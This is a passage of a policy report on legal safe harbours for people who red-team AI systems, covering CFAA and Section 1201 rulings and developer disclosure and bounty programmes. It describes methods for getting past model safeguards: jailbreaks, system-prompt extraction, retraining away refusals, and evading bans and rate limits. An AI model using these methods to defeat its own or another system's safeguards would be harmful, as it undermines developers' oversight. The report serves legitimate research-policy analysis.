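Another weakness is that the draft does not amend Latvia's criminal code. According to the explanatory note, permitted research would not count as the "arbitrary access" that the code punishes, but the note does not bind prosecutors or judges. Latvian researchers had recent reason to worry, because on 29 June, a month before the consultation opened, police began criminal proceedings against Elvis Strazdiņš, a security expert who had publicly analysed a breach at the state forestry company. *Policy Pulse* proposed that the ministry add the researcher's intent to the text and treat harm as evidence of carelessness, which the researcher could rebut. This seems sensible, since a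 reckless tester would still be liable.

### Britain's postponed defence

Britain has debated a legal defence for security researchers for years without passing one. The CyberUp Campaign, which represents part of the British security industry, wants judges to consider whether an act did more good than harm, whether it was proportionate, what the person intended, and whether they were competent to do it. This approach is more flexible than the Belgian list, but researchers would be less sure in advance whether they were protected. The competence test might also favour people with professional qualifications over the self-taught.

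In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said the government was looking at a statutory defence. In a House of Lords debate in July 2026, Lord Clement-Jones and other peers complained that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill contained none. The government answered that the defence belonged in a National Security Bill it had not yet published. *Policy Pulse* said the promised defence was reportedly narrow.

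### Prosecutors' objections and the replies

Prosecutors worry that any thief could use a defence for researchers by claiming to be one. Some cases are difficult. Crowell & Moring describe hackers who "prove" a flaw in a cryptocurrency system by transferring the money to themselves, then ask for a bounty before they return it. People regularly ask Krebs on Security for advice on reporting a flaw, and often realise that they went too far, for example by downloading a whole database when a few records would have been enough.

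Reformers reply that the conditions would exclude most thieves. In Belgium, a hacker would have to notify the authorities within a day, take nothing he did not need and ask for no ransom, so a thief would gain little by complying. This argument is persuasive for ordinary data theft, but less so for someone who reports only after noticing that the company has detected him. The deadline runs from the moment he discovers the flaw, and he alone may know when that was. Server logs would often show the date, but not always.

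A related objection is that prosecutors can already use their judgement, and that very few honest researchers end up in court. But judgement varies from one official to another. Sheriff Leonard in Iowa and the German court that fined the Modern Solution programmer could both have acted more sensibly. An investigation can also do serious damage even if nobody is charged. Some of the people whom Pisaniello and colleagues describe kept flaws to themselves because of the risk. A stranger offered one of them a large sum for his collection, which he said he considered but refused. When researchers do not trust a policy, more of them hold on to flaws that they could sell.

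The hardest objection for reformers to answer is that a statutory defence lets strangers test a system without its owner's consent. A hospital, for example, may have good reasons to keep them off its network. Reformers usually reply that criminals will test it anyway, which is true, but an extra crash caused by a researcher would be just as dangerous for patients. Lawmakers could exclude fragile systems, as Belgium does for some state bodies, or allow only methods that are very unlikely to disrupt them. Either choice would leave some of the most important computers with the least outside scrutiny.

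Legislators also have to decide who must prove good faith. If researchers must prove it, an honest one who kept poor notes may lose. If prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt, some dishonest people will escape conviction. A compromise would require the researcher to produce some evidence, such as a prompt report and a record of what she accessed, before the prosecutor has to disprove good faith. Most careful researchers already keep such records, since a company needs them to reproduce the flaw.

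## Where those protections fall short for AI testing

Suppose a researcher pays for a subscription to a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers. She wants to know how often it gives dangerous medical advice, such as telling a parent to give a toddler an adult dose of a painkiller. She asks questions a worried patient might ask and tries some jailbreaks. After 50 questions, the developer suspends her account. She opens another with a different email address and bank card, finishes the test and publishes the results.

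She had a good reason to continue. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 100 answers, she has only about a 40% chance of seeing it in 50 questions (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). She needs about 300 questions for a 95% chance. She didn't bypass a password or see anyone else's data, so her conduct looks milder than that of the researcher who opened a stranger's invoice. But lawmakers and prosecutors designed most existing protections for people who look for flaws like the one in the invoicing site.

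### Two accounts under the CFAA

The first account carries little risk under the CFAA. The company gave her access, and under *Van Buren*, using permitted access for a forbidden purpose does not violate the CFAA. The company could argue that its usage policy limited what she was authorized to access, and the Supreme Court left open whether a policy can do that. But the Justice Department's policy rules out charges merely for breaking the terms of a service open to the public.

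The second account is riskier, because she opened it after the company had shut her out. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a 2016 case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which users had shared their Facebook passwords with Power Ventures. The Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could still revoke Power Ventures' access, and that Power Ventures lacked authorisation if it continued after a cease-and-desist letter.

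A suspension notice may be less definite than such a letter. If it mentions only one account, the researcher can argue that the company still sold subscriptions to anyone who paid, including her. If it bars her from ever using the service again, that argument is weak, and she would also count as unauthorised under the Justice Department's policy. The wording could matter in Britain too, where prosecutors must prove that she knew she had no permission.

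### Research that is not about security

If prosecutors took an interest in the second account, the researcher would want to rely on the department's policy against charging good-faith research. That policy protects people who test for a "security flaw or vulnerability", and a wrong dose from a chatbot does not let anyone break into anything. The definition also mentions safety, but only in the part about how researchers must use what they learn. Her jailbreaks have a better claim to protection because they defeat a safeguard. The policy may therefore cover her jailbreaks but not the tests in which she poses as a patient, even though presumably many more of the chatbot's users are patients than attackers.

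Reporting the problem to the company may not protect her. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which supports legal protection for AI research, wrote that companies generally exclude non-security flaws from their disclosure policies. The safe harbour in such a policy would therefore probably not apply to her. The Belgian and Portuguese laws protect people who look for vulnerabilities, so she would have to persuade a court that bad medical advice counts as one.

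In April 2024 HackerOne asked the Justice Department to close this gap by protecting AI testers as well as security researchers. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne told McLaughlin that the testers were "looking for safety issues". That month the head of the department's computer crime section, John Lynch, wrote to the Copyright Office about the value of research into whether AI systems are safe and trustworthy. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy later reported that the department was exploring protections under the CFAA for people who disclose AI flaws. In May 2026, however, the charging policy still had its 2022 date and definition.

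### The 2024 petition on Section 1201

Lynch was writing about a petition for a new exemption from Section 1201. The petitioner, Weiss, wanted researchers to be able to look for bias in generative AI models, which produce text, images or other content. HackerOne, the technology policy firm OpenPolicy, a group of academics and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for security researchers, then asked for a broader exemption to cover "trustworthiness". This included discrimination, copyright infringement, fake sexual images and other harmful output, which would easily have included dangerous medical advice. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a summary of a meeting with the Copyright Office, describes the proposed research as "not limited to security or safety".

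Senator Mark Warner also wrote in support of the research. The opponents were a trade group for app developers, a coalition of copyright owners, and the two bodies that run the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), which contains the recommendations of the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, sets out their objections. They thought the exemption was too broad and might let people break the locks on any Blu-ray player with some AI in it. They also said legislators should make the rules for such a new technology.

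Their most effective objection was that the supporters had not identified a digital lock that researchers needed to break. Steven Englund, who spoke for the copyright owners, said an exemption would not help if researchers were abandoning projects because of terms of service, since the office "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability".

Perlmutter first narrowed the request to generative AI used over the internet, because almost all the evidence concerned such systems. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. If it did amount to copying, she thought all four factors courts weigh in judging fair use would favour the researchers. She nevertheless recommended refusing the exemption, on two grounds.

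The first was that the researchers' problems came from the developers' control of their own platforms. A developer can suspend an account, limit the number of questions or change the model in the middle of a study, and could still do so if Section 1201 did not exist. Perlmutter quoted a 2024 safe harbour proposal in which some of the supporters, Longpre and colleagues, concede that legal protection does not prevent suspensions.

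The second ground was that the researchers' methods did not seem to get around any measure that controls access to a copyrighted work.

| Method | Why the Register thought Section 1201 probably did not apply |
|---|---|
| Opening a new account after a ban | The researcher logs in with valid credentials, and most district courts that had considered this did not treat it as circumvention |
| Spacing out questions to stay within a limit | This is closer to obeying the limit than breaking it, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it |
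| Changing internet address to avoid a limit | The limit does not effectively control access to a work |
| Writing a jailbreak prompt | The system processes it like any other prompt, and countless other prompts get past the safeguards |
| Retraining a model so that it stops refusing | The original safety training does not effectively control access, and even harmless retraining can weaken it by accident |

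She distinguished all these methods from hacking the login system itself, which could violate Section 1201.

### The evidence that researchers were deterred

The supporters also had to show that Section 1201 was stopping lawful research, and they had little evidence of this. One of their examples, a study of jailbreaks called *Masterkey*, left the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, out of its main experiment, partly because repeated attempts led to suspended accounts. But the study did not mention a fear of copyright law, and it did not report any trouble testing chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

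The other example closely resembles the medical case. Gary Marcus and Reid Southen investigated whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. Midjourney banned Southen after he first reported his results. He opened two more accounts and finished the project, but Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees. Despite the warning in Midjourney's new terms, Perlmutter found no sign that the company had threatened Southen under Section 1201.

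The supporters argued that the law discouraged other people from starting. Perlmutter agreed that the supporters did not need to produce a threatening letter, but they had not named any project that anyone had dropped because of Section 1201. This standard is hard to meet because a researcher who quietly chooses another subject leaves little evidence. Still, the supporters could have collected accounts from AI researchers, since surveys of ordinary security researchers had found plenty of people willing to describe the projects they had abandoned.

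Perlmutter also thought an unnecessary exemption might do harm, since people could infer that any AI research outside it was illegal.

### The disagreement with NTIA

The Copyright Office must consult the Commerce Department's NTIA before it recommends exemptions. NTIA agreed with Perlmutter that opening new accounts and avoiding limits on questions did not break digital locks. But it disagreed about jailbreaks that extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions that developers often give a model and train it not to reveal. NTIA thought these jailbreaks got around a measure that protected the instructions. It therefore concluded that Section 1201 applied to at least some of the research, and it supported an exemption.

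NTIA also wanted to remove the condition that researchers own the device or have permission, which the supporters had copied from the security exemption. The condition would have made the new exemption nearly useless for hosted chatbots, because a researcher with the developer's permission does not need an exemption. But Perlmutter had "significant reservations" about removing it. Researchers would be using other people's servers against the owners' wishes, and running a large model is expensive. She worried that the extra costs might make it harder for developers to offer free or cheap services.

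As a fallback, NTIA asked Perlmutter to interpret the existing security exemption more broadly. It suggested that a biased or infringing answer might itself count as a "security flaw or vulnerability". On that reading, dangerous medical advice might also qualify. Perlmutter declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption and partly because its condition about permission would still exclude most of the research. She did not rule that the interpretation was wrong, so a defence lawyer could still propose it to the Justice Department, which uses the same definition.

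### Why supporters called the refusal a partial win

The Librarian of Congress followed Perlmutter's advice in October 2024 and refused the exemption. Responding for HackerOne in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, Cohen welcomed the finding that many common methods fell outside Section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrote that a researcher threatened under Section 1201 for using these methods may now have grounds to call the threat bogus.

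The Copyright Office's analysis makes a claim for statutory damages much less likely to succeed, and therefore less frightening. These damages are $200 to $2,500 per act, so someone who had used 100 jailbreak prompts could face a claim for $20,000 to $250,000 if each prompt counted as an act.

Perlmutter mostly wrote that these methods were unlikely to violate Section 1201, given the evidence before her, and a judge can disagree with her. Cohen therefore slightly overstated the decision when she wrote that it clearly stated that they do not. In a footnote, Perlmutter added that she was not approving of researchers who open new accounts in breach of a platform's terms. The refusal also left a gap in protection for people who do need to break a lock. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy thinks Section 1201 probably still forbids them to break encryption for AI research that is not about security.

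### The 2027 review

Perlmutter invited the supporters to return with better evidence and suggested that Congress might act. NTIA had little faith in the review process. In *Advancing Innovation in a Software-Enabled World*, Zambrano Ramos (2024) wrote for the agency that it had "nearly reached the limits" of what the statute allowed, and that researchers would have to wait until at least 2027 for another decision.

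Petitions for that decision were due on 24 August 2026. *Policy Pulse* counted four requests to renew the security research exemption. On 28 October the office announced that the Register intended to recommend renewing every exemption under review except one for repairing medical devices. Security researchers can therefore probably rely on theirs until October 2030.

The U.S. Copyright Office sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Its overview, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), identifies only a class on software repair and the contested medical exemption, so it is unclear from the overview whether anyone asked again for an exemption for AI research. The first evidence supporting any such request was due on 7 December 2026, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and supporters can reply until 22 March. If nobody asked, the next regular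 chance will come three years later.

### Usage policies and suspended accounts

Even a successful petition would leave the medical researcher without an account. The company can ban her without proving to a judge that she broke the law, or even its own rules. The Hacking Policy Council told the Copyright Office that bans can extend to a person's email address, internet address and credit card, sometimes with no chance to appeal. If she needs the same chatbot for other research, she would lose access for that too.

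A developer's usage policy may forbid the test itself. One study that the supporters cited listed 13 "forbidden scenarios" from OpenAI's usage policy at the time, including "Health Consultation" as well as malware, fraud and hate speech. A researcher who follows such a rule strictly cannot ask a model for health advice to test whether its answer is dangerous. Developers have sensible reasons for these rules, since a person who asks about lethal doses may be planning to use one and is hard to tell from a researcher. But a developer can also enforce the same rule against someone whose results would embarrass the company.

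The company could also sue her for breach of contract. It would have a stronger case over the second account, because she accepted the terms again knowing that the company objected to her test. If she gave a false name, it might also accuse her of deception. It would still struggle to prove that 250 more questions from a paying customer had cost it much.

Publishing the results is probably the step with the least legal risk. An ordinary subscriber has not usually promised to keep the chatbot's answers secret, and the Justice Department's definition favours someone who uses her findings to make a product safer. But publication tells the company who she is and what she did, and it may then close her second account too. She should also avoid repeating dangerous advice in a form that readers might follow. Researchers whose studies were before the Copyright Office added warnings, published only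 a few examples or cut harmful answers short.

Some tests produce material that is illegal in itself. The Hacking Policy Council gave the example of manipulating a model into generating child sexual abuse images. Realistic images of this kind can be illegal to make or possess even if no real child appears in them. Neither a developer's permission nor an exemption from the CFAA or Section 1201 changes that, because the offence has nothing to do with access to a computer. By contrast, a tester can generally keep a record of a model's dangerous medical advice without breaking the law.

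### A model on the researcher's own computer

If the company publishes the model's weights, the researcher can download them and ask as many questions as she likes, because she has no account for the company to suspend. The CFAA is barely relevant because she controls the computer. In 2024 the Register of Copyrights found no example of Section 1201 hindering research on a downloadable model. The licence may still restrict what she does, but the company cannot switch off her copy and may never learn about the test.

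She would learn less about the chatbot patients use, though. Developers add hidden instructions and filters to their hosted products, and these may block the bad advice the downloaded model gives or occasionally make it worse. Many of the strongest models also can't be downloaded.

Section 1201 can apply again when a model is inside a device. Suppose a researcher buys a home health monitor with an encrypted model that recommends insulin doses. She may break the encryption to find out whether a thief could read the patient's records, because that is security research on a device she owns. It is less clear that she may break it to find out whether the model recommends a fatal dose. She could argue that a fatal recommendation is a vulnerability, but the Register has declined to endorse that interpretation.

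### An agent on somebody else's website

In the last variation, the researcher asks an AI agent to buy medicine from an online pharmacy to see whether the agent chooses a safe product. The agent's developer has agreed to the test, but the pharmacy has not. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to such agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

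Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for the user. In March, Amazon won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order keeping the assistant out of its shop until the case was decided, but the Ninth Circuit cancelled it. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges reasoned that when a customer gives the assistant a task on Amazon's site, the customer accesses Amazon's computers and Perplexity does not. EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, thought this reasoning was legally and technically right.

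The ruling is good news for companies that make agents. For the researcher, the agent's visit to the pharmacy probably counts as her own. She is in much the same position as any other customer if the pharmacy lets her log in and shop, but if it has told her to stay away, sending software doesn't avoid the problem. An agent that went beyond her instructions would be a harder case, because the judges considered a user who had directed the agent to act.

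The decision is preliminary, finding only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the CFAA and its Californian equivalent. It also left open claims under contract and tort law, as *Policy Pulse* noted, so a pharmacy whose terms forbid automated shopping could still sue her for breaking them.

The Justice Department's policy may protect her less here than it did with the chatbot. She enters the pharmacy's computer to look for a flaw in the agent, and the policy does not clearly cover someone who tests one company's product on another company's system. She also has to avoid harming the pharmacy, which may pack an order she never wanted. She could avoid most of these problems by testing the agent on an imitation pharmacy on her own server. But the imitation would have only the products and warnings she thought to include, and the agent might make different mistakes on a real site.

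## Safe-harbour proposals for AI research

The researcher who tested a chatbot's medical advice needs the developer to promise not to sue her and not to close her account over the test. Longpre and colleagues proposed both promises in March 2024, calling the first a legal safe harbour and the second a technical safe harbour. One co-author, Reid Southen, had already lost three Midjourney accounts.

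A developer that adopts the proposed legal safe harbour promises not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. It treats the research as authorised under the CFAA and similar state laws, gives up any claim over bypassed digital locks, and waives the parts of its terms that would forbid the work. If somebody else sues the researcher, the developer will make it known that the researcher acted in good faith. In the June 2026 count of Fortune 100 policies, only Procter & Gamble's offered about this much protection.

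The proposal from Longpre and colleagues differs from an ordinary safe harbour mainly in its scope. The Justice Department protects people who look for security flaws, while the proposal extends the idea to any unwanted behaviour that a developer's usage policy normally forbids. The question about a toddler's painkiller and the jailbreaks would both qualify. In return, researchers must report their findings promptly, stay within the listed systems, leave other people's data alone, and keep the flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

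Longpre and colleagues write that such a promise protects researchers from civil liability but not from criminal charges. This slightly understates the protection under the CFAA, because a prosecutor has a weak case once the owner has authorised the access. The claim is correct for material that is illegal in itself, such as some generated images. For such material, Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue guidance or create their own protections.

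As evidence that the legal risk is real, they cite OpenAI's response to the New York Times's copyright lawsuit. OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed, alleging that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself against a large company with its own lawyers, so the case is weak evidence of how it would treat a graduate student. But it shows a developer may describe prompting as hacking when enough is at stake.

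### Keeping the account open

Under the technical safe harbour, the developer promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and to reinstate any that it penalises by mistake. It must not restrict research on the grounds that the results could hurt the company. It also offers an access programme with independent review, and a transparent appeals process for anyone it suspends.

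The risk of losing an account can affect what researchers study and share. Longpre and colleagues reported, based on their discussions, that testers had an incentive to choose milder subjects, such as harmless prompt tricks instead of dangerous ones, or text instead of images. Some testers shared their most sensitive findings only with close contacts, so other researchers could not check them.

A developer could fairly object that criminals will call themselves researchers. Suppose it flags 10,000 accounts in a month for asking dangerous questions, and 100 of them belong to real researchers. If 5% of the other users claim to be doing research, the developer receives 495 false claims and 100 true ones. The conversations behind the true and false claims may look much the same.

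Longpre and colleagues answer that their protection depends on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards. A thief who never reported a flaw would not be protected by calling himself a tester. This argument is convincing for lawsuits, where the developer loses little by waiting for the facts, but less so for account suspensions, which have to work quickly. Someone planning a poisoning could get an answer from the model while the company considers his appeal.

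Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest two ways to identify researchers in advance. In one, universities and nonprofits give access keys to people they trust and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role in research on Meta's social media data. They wanted the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that shares computing and data with researchers, to help choose the first partners.

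Under the other approach, the researcher registers her project with the developer before she starts, giving her name, access key, institution, timetable and the forbidden topics she intends to raise. If the developer's systems flag her account, staff look for her registration and may suspend her if they find none. If they find one, they check whether her institution is on an agreed list, whether her prompts match her plan, and whether she has published flaws without reporting them first. If they still have doubts, they can suspend her and call her supervisor. She can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who decides within about 30 days.

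This would suit a medical researcher at a university, who could register her 300 questions about doses in an afternoon. A self-employed hacker has no supervisor to call. Unless she joined one of the nonprofits on the list, such as EleutherAI, she would face much the same vetting that keeps independent hackers out of government testing.

Registration also alerts the developer to upcoming tests. A company that knew which account was about to test its medical answers could handle that account's questions with special care, which would make the product look safer than it is for patients. A university could reduce this risk by telling the developer only that an account belongs to a researcher, without saying what she is studying.

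### Who decides what counts as good faith

Longpre and colleagues also surveyed the early-2024 policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but found an appeals process at only three of the seven developers, not including Anthropic. They recorded no safe harbour at Google, Inflection or Midjourney. Cohere's usage policy allowed adversarial attacks if the tester reported harmful output immediately and used it only to document the attack.

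OpenAI had the broadest safe harbour of the seven, partly because it added "academic model safety research" to its policy after reading an early draft of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues thought the wording still left some doubt about which activities it covered.

They objected most strongly to a clause in which Meta and Anthropic kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. If the medical researcher's study reached the newspapers and embarrassed the company, the company could decide that she had acted in bad faith, and she would have no agreed standard for contesting that decision. A cautious researcher would therefore have little reason to rely on the company's promise.

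Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* has the same clause, but adds that the company will generally presume good faith if the researcher follows its rules. This helps researchers because they can read the rules before they start, though "generally" lets the company make exceptions. Developers have a reason to want the final say on who acted in good faith, since an extortionist should not keep his protection by insisting that he meant well. But they can exclude extortionists by naming the conduct they will not protect, as OpenAI does in its Bugcrowd bounty policy, which denies safe harbour to anyone who uses threats to get a response.

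*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, found that almost a year after the 2024 proposal, no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

### HackerOne's 2026 framework

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any of its customers can adopt. The company had previously asked the Justice Department how the department's policy on good-faith research applied to AI. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, without further guidance from the department, Ilona Cohen thought industry should do the groundwork itself.

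A company that adopts the framework treats good-faith AI research as authorised, promises not to take legal action, grants a limited exemption from restrictive terms of service, and supports researchers against third-party claims. HackerOne requires researchers to use their findings primarily to promote the safety or security of the AI system or its users. The medical test easily meets this condition. Withholding results until the company pays may fail it, as may causing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, or copying a model to build a competing product.

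According to HackerOne's customer guide, *Safe Harbor*, the company's older safe harbour for ordinary security research is on by default for new programmes, but customers have to switch on the AI version themselves. They then need HackerOne's help to switch it off. The guide lists several proposals that the AI safe harbour is consistent with, including *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper on how outsiders should report flaws in general-purpose AI.

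Adopting the framework does not change which systems outsiders may test. If a bank displayed the AI badge on its HackerOne page but listed only its website, someone who tested the bank's chatbot would still be outside the programme. Researchers therefore have to check the list of systems as well as the badge.

HackerOne agrees with Longpre et al. that a company should not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. The researcher and the company should try to agree and, if they cannot, look to common best practices. This works reasonably well for the invoice flaw, because security specialists have spent decades arguing about how many records a tester may open. AI testers have far fewer established practices to rely on. Longpre et al. found that their colleagues disagreed about when to warn a developer before publication, and even about whether to publish prompts at all.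 HackerOne's guide also names nobody to settle disputes, so a company that refused to agree would in practice get its way unless the matter reached a court.

The guide tells companies not to withdraw protection retroactively, so that researchers need not fear a later change of mind. It makes an exception where there is clear evidence of bad faith, on the grounds that the safe harbour never applied in such cases. A hostile company would presumably claim that this exception applies, but the requirement for clear evidence still protects the researcher better than a clause that leaves the decision to the company's sole discretion.

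Companies have a selfish reason to adopt the framework. Some privacy laws treat authorised access differently from a breach, so a company that has authorised testing may not have to report a breach when a researcher sees customer data. HackerOne presents this only as a possibility because the laws are unclear. Customers might still reasonably want to know that a researcher saw their data.

HackerOne's announcement includes no promise to keep accounts open. The exemption from terms of service would help the medical researcher argue that the company should not have suspended her, but it would not give her a way to appeal. The framework's effect also depends on which companies adopt it. Johnson reported that leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control over outside research. Anthropic runs its security bounty on HackerOne's platform, but its rules for the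 bounty let Anthropic alone decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, which HackerOne advises against.

### What the developers' own programmes cover

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. It covers agents that attackers can hijack, agents that take harmful actions, and leaks of OpenAI's confidential information. It excludes general jailbreaks. OpenAI may reward reports of flaws outside the listed categories case by case, if the flaw creates a direct path to user harm and OpenAI could take a discrete step to fix it.

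Advice to give a toddler an adult dose creates a path to harm. It may still fail the second condition, because OpenAI's policy on Bugcrowd says model safety issues are not discrete bugs and often need substantial research. But in what may be an older version of that policy, OpenAI promises safe harbour for "model issues research" that follows the rules. OpenAI therefore appears willing to protect some research that it will not pay for. For a tester who only wants to publish her results, that protection matters more than the reward.

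OpenAI's publication rules require researchers to keep vulnerabilities confidential until the company authorises their release, which it aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report. If the rules also apply to model issues, and OpenAI misses its target, the medical researcher has to either stay silent or lose the safe harbour's protection. Under the 2024 proposal, she would agree on a publication date in advance.

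Anthropic also separates security from model behaviour. Its security bounty excludes jailbreaks and harmful answers, though it gives an email address for reporting them. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Accepted applicants get free access to a version of the latest model with its current safeguards, but may use it only for authorised testing. This solves the account problem for them, but nobody could use the programme to study painkillers. OpenAI has a similar private programme for biological risks, and in 2026 it raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000.

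OpenAI also maintains a network of testers it has selected. Johnson reported that OpenAI decides which of them to call on, and that some might work as little as five to ten hours a year. These testers have permission to do their work, but they depend on the company for their next assignment.

Google said in 2023 that it would expand its bounties to reward research on AI safety and security. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that Google, unlike most of the seven developers they examined, explained some of its decisions to block prompts, but they found no appeals process.

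### Dangerous findings and trade secrets

Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but need the company's consent to reveal any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. Anthropic's disclosure policy for ordinary security flaws is more open. In the text Johnson quotes, the company supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

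Developers have a good reason to keep universal jailbreaks secret. A published one could help thousands of people get instructions for making a biological weapon, and the 90 days that researchers usually allow for a fix may not be enough. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre discuss this danger in their 2024 proposal to Congress, and reply that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. That is true of a capable intelligence service, but it is a poor argument for publishing working instructions, because a less capable criminal might never have found them.

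The argument for openness is much stronger for the medical test. Parents who use a chatbot would want to know that it gives bad advice about painkillers, and attackers gain nothing from learning this. A sensible safe harbour would let researchers publish the type of failure and how often it happened, and allow a longer delay before publishing prompts that give people a dangerous ability. Secrecy about repaired jailbreaks is harder to justify on safety grounds, though an old jailbreak may still work on another company's model or return in a new form.

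It may have more to do with trade secrets. Anthropic's agreement also covers details of its classifiers, its test questions and information about the models. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that admitting more researchers makes it harder to ensure that all of them protect such material, but reply that standard disclosure policies already forbid publicising it. This does not fully resolve the problem, because the confidential material can be the evidence a researcher needs to publish. A researcher who extracts a chatbot's hidden instructions, for example, might discover that the developer told it to recommend a sponsor's medicine. OpenAI's rules require a tester who comes across confidential company data to stop, report it and delete her copies, which would leave her with little to publish.

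HackerOne distinguishes better between good-faith research and suspect conduct. Its example of suspect conduct is copying a model to create a competing product, so a researcher who works out how a filter behaves in order to show that it fails should still count as acting in good faith.

### Third parties that no developer can bind

A developer's safe harbour binds only that developer. HackerOne's template tells researchers that the company adopting it cannot authorise research on other companies' AI systems and that third parties do not have to honour its promise. So if a pharmacy adopts the framework for a chatbot built on another company's model, the model's developer can still suspend the account or object to the jailbreaks.

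The problem is worse for agents. OpenAI's safety bounty invites tests of the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data, but requires testers to comply with the terms of every third party involved. A researcher who tests a shopping agent on a pharmacy's site must therefore follow the pharmacy's terms as well as OpenAI's. This is fair to the pharmacy, which never agreed to the test, but it rules out testing on any site whose terms forbid automated visitors, even though ordinary users might send their agents there.

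GitHub, which hosts software projects, has partly solved this problem for its own bounty. It shares a report's technical details with an affected company only after telling the researcher and getting the company's promise not to take legal action against her. It reveals her name only with her written permission. This works when the affected company needs information that GitHub holds. It would not help much with the pharmacy, whose own records would probably show the visit and the name on the order.

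Both HackerOne and Longpre and colleagues want the developer to support a researcher if a third party sues her. A statement that she acted with the developer's permission would help her reputation and might help in court, but it would not cover her legal fees. A developer that benefits from tests on other people's systems could offer to pay those fees, but it would then want much more say over what she does.

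### Reports written by machines

A safe harbour also makes it less risky to send bad reports, which people can now write with almost no effort using AI. The developers of curl closed their bounty in 2026 because of reports that sounded credible but were nonsense. Google has temporarily stopped accepting reports about product vulnerabilities through its reward programme for open-source software, according to SecurityWeek. Machine-written reports are a plausible reason, but Google may have had another.

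The harm comes from the time people spend sorting reports. Suppose a company receives 100 useful reports and 200 useless ones a month, and each takes an hour to check. It spends three hours for every useful report. If AI raises the number of useless reports to 2,000, it spends 21 hours for every useful one, and the useful ones wait in the same queue. Flaws in AI systems make this worse because reviewers often need more than one attempt to confirm them.

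OpenAI limits the problem by requiring that a reported agent hijack work at least half the time. If an attack works half the time, a reviewer who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once (1 − 0.5⁵). A wrong dose that appears once in 100 answers takes about 300 attempts to confirm with similar confidence. But a high threshold excludes some serious flaws. A hijack that works one time in ten is still dangerous, because an attacker can keep emailing the victim's agent until it succeeds. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which worked about half the time, would have been a borderline case.

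Anthropic accepts only approved applicants for its jailbreak programme, which keeps out most poor reports but also excludes talented newcomers with no track record. A less restrictive approach would let newcomers send a few reports and raise their limit when one proves useful. Companies could also ask for the full set of prompts, the number of attempts and the number of failures. An AI can invent these details too, but the company can rerun the prompts automatically before a person reads the report.

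None of this requires a company to weaken its legal promise. People send machine-written reports mainly in the hope of a reward, and a safe harbour need not offer one. A company that can't cope with the reports its bounty attracts could close the bounty and still promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith. HackerOne recommends that protection apply from the start of the research, whether or not the researcher accepts certain terms when she submits a report.

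### Proposals for Congress

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) proposed government action in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in June 2024. They had reason to doubt that voluntary promises would be enough. Leading developers had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but Klyman and colleagues thought few had kept their word almost a year later. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, but several companies had indicated that they would not change their policies until the government made them.

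Klyman and colleagues' first proposal would expand a Pentagon bug bounty. Congress had already ordered the Pentagon to create the bounty for the large AI models it was adopting, but only for security vulnerabilities. Their draft clause would add "unsafe model behaviors". The draft would also require the Pentagon to ensure, where appropriate, that its contracts allow participation.

The contract clause is the most practical part because it deals with the main obstacle to government invitations to hackers. The Pentagon cannot by itself authorise strangers to attack a commercial model, but it can refuse to buy one unless the developer allows it. If the developer sells much the same model to the public, civilians would also benefit from any repair. However, the clause would cover only models that the Pentagon uses, which probably excludes a chatbot for worried parents, and officials could easily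 use the words "where appropriate" to exempt a developer that objected.

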